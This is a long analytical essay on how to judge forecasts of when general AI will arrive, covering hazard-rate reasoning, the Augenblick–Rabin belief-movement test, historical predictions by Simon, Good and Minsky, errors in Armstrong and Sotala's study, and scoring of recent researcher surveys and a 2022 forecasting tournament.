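A forecaster who keeps saying that general AI is twenty years away may be perfectly consistent. Suppose that in each year it hasn't yet arrived, it has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving. The chance of getting through twenty years without it is then 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so the median arrival date is twenty years away. If it hasn't arrived after a decade, the yearly chance is still 3.4% and the median is still twenty years away. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years that has already lasted a century has an even chance of lasting another twenty years.

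So a predicted date that keeps moving later does not by itself refute a forecaster. Each year without general AI still counts against the forecast, but only at the slow rate worked out above. Fifty such years had a probability of about 18% on this view. They would be serious evidence against it, favoring by more than 5 to 1 somebody who had been sure general AI wouldn't come in that time.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts, which the AI Futures Project set out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, are a shorter case. His median for AGI was 2027 in December 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. If "2027" means the middle of that year, as in the group's graph, the date was about four and a half years away at first and nearly five years away three years later. Three years without AGI would not be surprising under a constant hazard with a median of four and a half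 years, which gives that outcome a probability of more than 60%. Kokotajlo also gave reasons for the later date besides the passage of time, including slower gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians about a year and a half earlier.

Ord reproduces a graph in which the Metaculus crowd's average forecast of the time to AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. With a constant hazard, the forecast would have stayed at 50 years, so the crowd hasn't behaved like the sceptics' forecaster.

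#### When the hazard is itself uncertain

A forecaster who sticks to 3.4% through fifty years without AGI is assuming that those years are no evidence about whether 3.4% was right. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the classic way to learn from such years, Laplace's rule of succession, for a person who knows only that N years have passed without AGI. If every possible yearly chance of AGI seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of AGI next year is 1/(N + 2), and the median date is N + 1 years away. For someone who knows nothing else about AI, each year without AGI should therefore move the median date two years later.

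Counting from 1956, when AI began as a field, the rule gives about a 1.4% chance of AGI next year. It also gives a 50% chance of AGI within the first year, which is absurd. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Coefficient Giving, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, fixes this by letting the user choose the first year's probability. He favoured a value between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and admitted in the online discussion, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced that range.

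Someone who starts out more pessimistic about AGI can end up more hopeful after years without it. Suppose that in 1956 two people each gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Assuming it is possible, one follows Laplace and gives it a 1 in 2 chance of arriving in the first year, while the other gives it 1 in 100. By 2020 both have seen 64 years without AGI. The first person had given that outcome a probability of only 1 in 65 if AGI is possible, so their probability that it is impossible rises from 20% to 94%, and their chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 1%. The second had given the same outcome 61%, so their probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and they still give a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036. The first person ends up less hopeful because they had put too much probability on AGI arriving in the early years.

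This approach treats each year as another try at the same thing. A reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called it useless for that reason, since there was never a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability of success. The complaint is fair, because if general AI needs more computing power than existed in the 1960s, those years weren't a failed attempt at it in any useful sense, and they aren't evidence against the views of people who think it does.

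If forecasters expect the chance of general AI arriving to rise each year, later years without it count more against their forecast than early ones. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 2% in the first year, rising by two points a year to 20% in year ten, while another puts it at a steady 2%. Five years without general AI favour the steady forecast by only 1.2 to 1, but ten favour it by 2.7 to 1. Many people who expect general AI soon think they are now in the steep part of such a curve. They can reasonably dismiss the decades without it before 2020, but another five years without it would be evidence against their view.

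#### A concentrated forecast that misses

A forecast would refute the person who made it if it put most of the probability on a period that then passed without general AI. Someone might say in 2026 that general AI is 90% likely by the end of 2028, in 2029 that it is 90% likely by the end of 2030, and in 2031 that it is 90% likely by the end of 2032. If it still hasn't arrived by 2033, three things have happened that each had a 10% chance by that person's own account, and the chance of all three was 1 in 1,000. That record is damning and the twenty-year forecaster's isn't, even though the twenty-year forecaster's date moves by far more than four years over a working life.

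A concentrated forecast can also be wrong because progress is faster than predicted. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from an outside estimate that the speed-up was about that large. If the estimate is right, the result favors a rival model that had given it a 20% chance over theirs by at least 5 to 1. They described their model as wrong and listed possible causes.

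### One arrival, many questions

One arrival date can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and asking more questions about that date helps less than it seems to. If somebody gives probabilities for general AI by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and so on to 2046, a scoring website could compute twenty Brier scores, but a single date determines all of them. If general AI arrives in 2029, the first two questions will already have resolved "no", and the other eighteen will resolve "yes" at the same time.

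Questions about smaller milestones have a milder form of this problem. A better generation of models raises the length of the software tasks AI can complete, the amount the companies earn and the scores on benchmarks. If a forecaster's errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information about the forecaster's average error as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty questions are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 4 if it is 0.2. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand carry less information than two independent ones.

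Suppose a forecaster says 80% each time when the true frequency is 60%. On twenty independent questions, we should expect about 12 hits instead of 16, a gap of roughly two standard deviations, which is enough to raise suspicion. On the equivalent of two questions, nobody could detect the overconfidence.

The predictions in *AI 2027* are an example of correlated forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) checked many of them and reported that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Much of this scorecard measures whether the scenario got the pace of progress right, because most of the dated predictions will succeed or be late together depending on that pace.

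The same update has an example of the mistake in reverse. The group estimated when AI could take over an AI company's coding in three ways: from METR's measurements of task length, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from company revenue. Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods had "independently" given similar dates, and took this as some reason for more confidence. He meant that he had chosen the inputs without first working out the results. But one person chose all the inputs, and all three quantities respond to the same few AI models, so the estimates could agree even if they were all wrong.

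The correlation is not perfect, though. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at sixteen resolved questions whose answers clearly pointed to faster or slower progress (it counted "less safe" as faster). Progress was faster than Metaculus had predicted on eight of them and slower on the other eight. If a single trend had driven all the outcomes, the split should have been far more lopsided.

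Fourteen of those sixteen answers also fell outside the middle half of the predicted range, when only about eight should have. If the sixteen questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 500 tries. If shared causes mean they provide only as much evidence as four independent questions, missing all four would happen about one time in sixteen, which is only mildly suspicious. There is even less evidence from long-range questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that, as of March 2023, Metaculus had only eight questions on any topic with scorable forecasts from five years before the answer came.

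### A test that needs no outcome

We can check some forecasters before their questions resolve by looking at how they change their minds. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the idea that people who keep revising a probability should, on average, be learning something and therefore becoming more certain.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the subject and however the news arrives.

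To prove this, suppose the probability is p now and will be q after the next piece of news. A rational forecaster must expect q to equal p on average, since anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. The average of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q² minus p², and so is the average fall from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q).

In their example, a forecaster estimates the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. She starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, she drops to 0% and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, as the rule requires, although no single run has exactly that much.

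Now take a forecaster who gives general AI by some fixed date a probability of 50%, then 30%, then 60%, then 80%.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The forecaster has moved nearly twice as much as the gain in certainty can account for. All of the excess comes from the second step, where the probability went back through the middle. (A step that starts at exactly 50% can never show an excess, since the two quantities are then equal by arithmetic.)

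This person could still be rational, because the rule is about averages and good evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding a total movement of about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Our forecaster would need about fifteen swings of thirty points to reach even 1.31. The test gets sharper with several sequences, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against using its main version until the combined movement is at least 3.

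With enough data, excess movement in forecasts can be detected. Between 2011 and 2014, more than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and on average their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests why. In an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. AI news supplies weak evidence every week, so forecasts of general AI may also move too much.

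#### Greenblatt's three numbers

To apply the test to general AI, we need a series of probabilities that the same milestone will be reached by the same date, and very few people publish that. The AI Futures Project's past forecasts are mostly medians. Augenblick and Rabin show that without knowing how uncertain a forecaster was, we can't tell from a series of expected values whether the changes were rational. Medians published without their spreads have the same problem. The milestone has also shifted slightly. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas earlier it was unclear whether they did.

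At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029. By August he had lowered this to about 15%, because the unusually rapid progress he had thought plausible for 2025 had not appeared (Greenblatt 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). In spring 2026 he raised it to 26% after several models exceeded his expectations.

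His movement is 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022, while his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. He changed his mind twice in fifteen months and ended roughly where he began, no more certain, which looks like a failure of the test.

This is far too little for anyone to fail the test. A combined movement of 3 would take about 135 series like this one. Greenblatt also warns that his numbers are unstable and that he had revised them over the previous week just by thinking. If each figure varies randomly with a standard deviation of five percentage points, that alone adds about 0.01 to the expected excess, more than a third of the excess we observe. His spring post also gives 30% for a weaker version of the milestone, and using that figure by mistake would raise the movement by nearly half.

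The final outcome could reverse this impression. If he stays at 26% until the deadline and the automation hasn't happened, his forecast will then drop from 26% to zero. His total movement would be 0.09, against an initial uncertainty of 0.19, so he would seem to have moved too little. In a later interview, Patel's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, but that doesn't help here because it doesn't give a probability for the old deadline.

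*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* instead pooled many forecasts, including 199 questions about AI, and could not reject rational updating. But it computed the ratio of movement to certainty gained for each question and then averaged the ratios. Augenblick and Rabin warn against this because a few questions with almost no gain can dominate the average. Dividing the average movement on the AI questions (0.0219) by their average fall in uncertainty (0.0144) gives 1.52, compared with 1.25 for Metaculus questions of all kinds. A ratio of 1.52 would mean that the forecasts moved about 50% more than the crowd's learning justified. The total movement, about 4.4, passes the threshold of 3. However, the questions share causes and the people answering them change from month to month, so these results are only a reason to suspect that the crowd overreacts to AI news.

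A forecaster can pass the test and still be badly wrong about AI. Augenblick and Rabin note that people will pass if they update sensibly from a mistaken view of how the evidence arises, or if they miss part of the evidence. Someone who gave general AI by 2035 a 20% chance this year, then stopped reading about the subject and kept the same forecast, would pass until 2035.

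## Reading the record of predictions made before 2016

Another year without general AI is only weak evidence for or against today's forecasts, so many people judge them by the forecasts experts made decades ago. Most of the famous ones failed, and people usually conclude that experts have been promising thinking machines since the 1950s and have always been wrong. But critics quote some of these predictions in ways that change their meaning, a journalist may have invented one, and the best-known statistical finding about such forecasts came from a misread spreadsheet.

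### Simon, Newell and Good

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition"; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

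The chess prediction is better specified than many of today's. It includes an ability, a threshold, a deadline and a condition that voids it, and lacks only a probability. It still failed badly, because IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until May 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in *Science*, described the win as the culmination of 22 years of engineering, so the successful effort began about eight years after the deadline.

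The theorem prediction hadn't come true by 1967 either, though AI has since done far more than Simon predicted. His music prediction is harder to score, because only the word "considerable" distinguished it from something he thought had already happened. He told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting.

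None of the four is a forecast of general AI. Simon did say about general AI that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he said only that this would happen "in a visible future". Anyone who cites the speech as a failed ten-year forecast of general AI is using the deadline from the chess prediction. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, thinks Simon probably meant the next few decades, which is a reasonable guess.

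Simon's most quoted claim is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "doing any work that a man can do". The entry *Herbert A. Simon* in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, dates this to a 1965 book and gives it a deadline of 1985. Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay, which moves the deadline to 1980, but the prediction had not come true by either date.

In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was talking about human-level AI. That seems too generous, because comparative advantage depends on who is *relatively* better at a task. As Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of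 Work*, a manager who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still do many of them. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" and said that the next generation's economic problems would be problems of scarcity.

So he made separate forecasts about capability and employment. The capability forecast was wrong, but Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide the work hold up remarkably well. Hinton's remark about radiologists, by contrast, was roughly right about the machines and wrong about the jobs.

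The mathematician I. J. Good returned to the subject several times, and Muehlhauser quotes four of his forecasts.

| Year | What Good forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so 1972 to 1989, if it came within a century |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" before the century ended |
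| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is a higher bar than general AI. Nobody had built one by 2004, so every date in the table passed without one. The misses aren't equally serious. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, the 1965 forecast counts against Good by at most 2.5 to 1, even compared with someone who thought such a machine impossible. The 1970 forecast gave a fairly narrow range around 1994, and its miss would count for more if Good had said how sure he was of that range.

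Good also pushed his date back by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970, or two years for each year that passed. By coincidence, Laplace's rule of succession would have moved his median at the same rate.

### The sentence Minsky denied

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) wrote that Marvin Minsky of MIT had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers supposedly found this a little wishful and asked for fifteen years. Both deadlines, 1978 and 1985, passed without such a machine.

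Minsky said he had never made the prediction. According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a rebuttal after the article appeared, and in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". He remembered believing instead that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, a line he credited to his colleague John McCarthy. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky using that line dates from 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered his earlier view in his own favor. His denial is harder to dismiss, because by these accounts he issued it on seeing the article, years before the prediction could be proved wrong.

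Darrach was a poor witness in any case. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the robot's name. He also described the robot rolling down a corridor at four miles an hour and inspecting one room after another, but Bert Raphael, who helped run the project, said the team was switching computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him.

The quotation still circulates as fact. The Los Angeles Times (1997) repeated it without a caveat, and Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* grades it as incorrect without mentioning the denial. A fair list would attribute it to Darrach or leave it out. Even without it, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote under his own name that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", but most were still outside it thirty years later.

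### What the sceptics got wrong

Sceptics have been wrong too, usually when they called something impossible. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers can't have intuition, and that translation requires it because words don't correspond one to one across languages. Computers now translate well enough for people to rely on them every day. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading Taube's book after four chapters, adds that Taube seemed to think machine learning was impossible while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers.

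Hubert Dreyfus's record is harder to judge. Dreyfus, a philosopher, wrote a hostile report on AI for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. According to Muehlhauser, Dreyfus often wrote that some feat was impossible for a "digital computer", but made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time, which relied on explicit rules for manipulating symbols. If one of today's neural networks performs the feat, the claim about all digital computers is false, because neural networks run on them, but the narrower claim is not refuted. Muehlhauser judges the 1965 critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

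Dreyfus deserves some credit for his narrower claim because he had put the qualification in the original report. He would deserve none if he had added it only after losing. But his argument was about which methods would fail, and Muehlhauser reports no date from him for when better ones might succeed, so nobody can score him against Simon on timing.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put dates on some of his predictions. In 1963 he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from imitating the brain's nerve cells "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and he was right. He was less specific about machines that might outsmart people and take over, saying only that this bridge was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it", which nobody could show to be wrong for a very long time.

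Other sceptics made claims that were even harder to prove wrong. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a 1968 opinion piece in *Management Science*, said that management would not be automated "by 1975 or ever" if automation meant making all decisions in advance and doing without judgment, but it rejected that definition. An essay in *American Heritage* described real conversation with a computer as an "ever-receding dream". People now have such conversations all the time, but the essay gave no date, so its defenders could say it was right when it appeared.

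At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce was right to ask, but Minsky doesn't answer him in the exchange that Muehlhauser reproduces.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Quotations show only what a few well-known people said. For a broader view, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 about when human-level AI would arrive.

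Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median answer to a survey, and the year to which a forecaster attached a 50% probability. If a forecaster had given a date only for AI above or below human level, he used that date unchanged. These rules are sensible, but they discard most of what a forecaster said about uncertainty. McCarthy estimated in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", which the midpoint rule would convert to a forecast of 2229. "Within thirty years" could mean fifteen years if read as a range or thirty if read as an end date, and Armstrong had to decide such cases from the surrounding text.

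The resulting dates disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. They also clustered, with 34 of the 95 putting AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check the prediction during the researcher's career. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year, the expected date would also stay a fixed number of years away, so the clustering doesn't prove that any particular person chose a date for convenience. But it is odd that so many people using different methods arrived at about the same distance, which suggests that some of them did.

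Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a second piece of folklore, the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the gaps between the predicted date and the expected death were spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would fall that close by chance, which is only slightly below the observed share.

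Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they clustered around the same number of years ahead as the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors, but this similarity is weak evidence that they do. If people in every decade tend to say that general AI is "twenty years" away, old and new predictions will look alike even if the new ones turn out to be right.

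### The misread column

The study's most damaging result was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, which suggested that expertise added nothing. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) of AI Impacts showed that this result came from a mistake. The published data didn't classify anyone as an expert or a non-expert, but one column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". There were 62 predictions labeled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts in the study, and 33 without that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column as showing who was an expert.

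AI researchers who explained their reasoning had therefore counted as non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others were in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions but not others.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual background. AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on general AI.

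| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but the groups look quite different. Nobody can yet tell whether the experts are more accurate, because a forecast of 2040 can't be checked until then. Their knowledge may not even be the reason their dates differ. People who think general AI is near have more reason to work on it, so the experts may have been optimistic before they entered the field.

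After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely and still don't fit the Maes–Garreau law, because neither finding depended on the faulty column. The bunching remains but is weaker. It has nearly vanished among people outside the field, and the new band of 10 to 25 years is wider than the old one, so it should contain more predictions even without any bunching.

The sample is also lopsided. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts by individuals from the same collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, futurists who knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute had close ties to the last two groups, so its researchers would have found those forecasts easily. The tendency to predict general AI in about twenty years may therefore reflect the habits of one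 social circle.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases, including Dreyfus and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. They reached a similar verdict, finding that experts were generally overconfident. Their evidence doesn't rely on the misread column, but it is limited to predictions that became famous.

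### A poll from 1972

One source from the period avoids that difficulty. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

Darrach had claimed two years earlier that all the AI researchers he asked expected such a machine, and that fifteen years was a common estimate. Most of the scientists in the poll expected it to take much longer, and their median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is further away than the median in almost every survey since. She also notes that 63 people answered this question, while the Singularity Institute's collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980.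 If the poll and the famous quotations disagree, the quotations are more likely to be the outliers.

The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone whose estimate was thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. It also came after several years of disappointment. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for such projects. So we can use the poll to correct Darrach's account of 1970, but not to infer what the same people would have said in 1957.

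From his reading of the histories, Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. A second boom came in the early 1980s, but he thinks its main promise was expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring a computer order. The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, near the peak of that boom, when senior researchers used it to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high. The Singularity Institute's collection contains only three published forecasts by individuals from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power.

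This is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers have announced general AI every year since 1956. Some of the field's most prominent people did so for about fifteen years before most of them stopped, and many of their colleagues disagreed with them at the time. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than fifteen hours of study, and would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty. He admits that he knows how the predictions turned out, so he may be giving himself too much credit in the second guess.

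### Why the failures come in first

Until general AI exists, a prediction of when it will arrive can fail but can't succeed. A forecast of general AI by 1985 failed on 1 January 1986, while a forecast of general AI by 2040 can't fail until 2041. Every prediction settled before general AI arrives is therefore a failure, however good or bad the forecasters were, and these failures will keep accumulating with no successes to compare them with.

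The record is biased in favour of sceptics. Everyone who said "not by 1985" was right, including those with terrible reasons. Someone who says "never", as the philosopher John Lucas did in 1961, citing a theorem in logic, can't be proved wrong until general AI arrives. When it does, every "never" will be proved wrong at once, and every open forecast that it would arrive by some later date will come true, including the lucky guesses.

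The 1972 poll shows how much a list of failures leaves out. By the end of 2022 nearly three in five of its respondents had been too optimistic, and an archive could quote every one of them. The remaining 42% had said more than fifty years and were right, but they would have no place in the archive. If we treat the spread of answers as a rough probability, the panel as a whole gave about a 42% chance to what actually happened, which is a respectable forecast. (This is generous, since nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.)

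The bias also grows because some predictions are easier to quote than others. Simon's "any work that a man can do" fits in a headline, while Shannon's doubts take up several paragraphs and end in questions. Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers, so a collection of them leans optimistic even before anyone selects from it.

### Few predictions are exact enough to score

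Even without the old quotations, the record of experts in other fields gives some reason to distrust predicted dates for general AI. According to research that Armstrong and Sotala summarise, expert judgment tends to be good when experts face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting when general AI will arrive is a unique task with almost no feedback.

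Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only effort and money from work that needs a new idea. People can predict the first kind fairly well. Video games come out late, but seldom absurdly late, and the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate for decades. New ideas are harder to predict. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, so they thought a solution was probably not imminent. They noted that mathematicians seldom even try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem. A forecaster who dates general AI by extrapolating computing power assumes that it needs only effort and money, and has to show that it doesn't also need a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters didn't do this.

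Most old predictions are too vague to test even these points. Only 95 of the 257 predictions in the collection (37%) gave a date that Armstrong could use, and he had to interpret many of those.

Alan Turing's 1950 prediction is one of the exceptions. He wrote that by about the year 2000 a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner, after five minutes of conversation, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. No program managed this in time. A judge of an annual contest of this kind, which began in 1991, wrote in the *American Heritage* essay that he could always spot the computer after a couple of questions.

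Yet even this prediction appears in two versions. Armstrong and Sotala describe it as a 30% pass rate, which matches what Turing wrote. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says Turing predicted that the computer would fool a person 70% of the time. A program that fooled 40% of its questioners in 2000 would have met Turing's threshold but not the one Brooks attributes to him.

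## Scoring forecasts made since 2016

Forecasts made since 2016 are easier to score than Turing's or Simon's, because many more of them come with a date, a definition and a number. Nearly all the forecasts that have come due concern narrower things than general AI, such as test scores, mathematical feats and company revenue. Most panels underestimated progress on these, while a few forecasters, including several heads of AI companies, overestimated it.

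### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The blogger Scott Alexander checked their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. By his count the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. They had expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judges that it did so that year.

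AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, most of them new. Their forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander could compare the new forecasts with actual dates for nine milestones on his list. All nine were reached earlier than the median respondent expected, eight of them outside the 90% range.

AI had already reached some of the milestones when AI Impacts sent out its survey in 2022. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, but respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2025, which it had done in 2021. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so concluded that they had misunderstood the question. But ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended,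 reached five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers give a number of years that sounds right rather than work out a date. Someone who says "about six years" for anything hard but feasible will look accurate if the event is six years away, but far off if it is three months away. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and moved six years if they always gave the same number of years, so the result was halfway between the two. If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly because of when AI Impacts happened to ask.

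The even score for 2016 was also provisional, because the hardest milestones were still decades from their forecast dates. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, while those in 2022 expected this in 2037. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Alexander therefore could not see the 2016 survey's worst error, of about forty years, when scoring it.

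AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 respondents in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. If the median respondent assumed a constant yearly chance of success, a date of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The implied chance is lower if they expected the yearly odds to improve over time.

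### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It gave 169 experts and superforecasters months to think, whereas surveys ask busy people for quick answers. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, though few persuaded anyone. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group had assigned to each result.

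| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but the results aren't independent, because they all depend on how quickly the same few language models improved. If the forecasters' errors on the four questions have a correlation of 0.5, the questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1. That is still decent evidence that the experts had the better view of AI in 2022.

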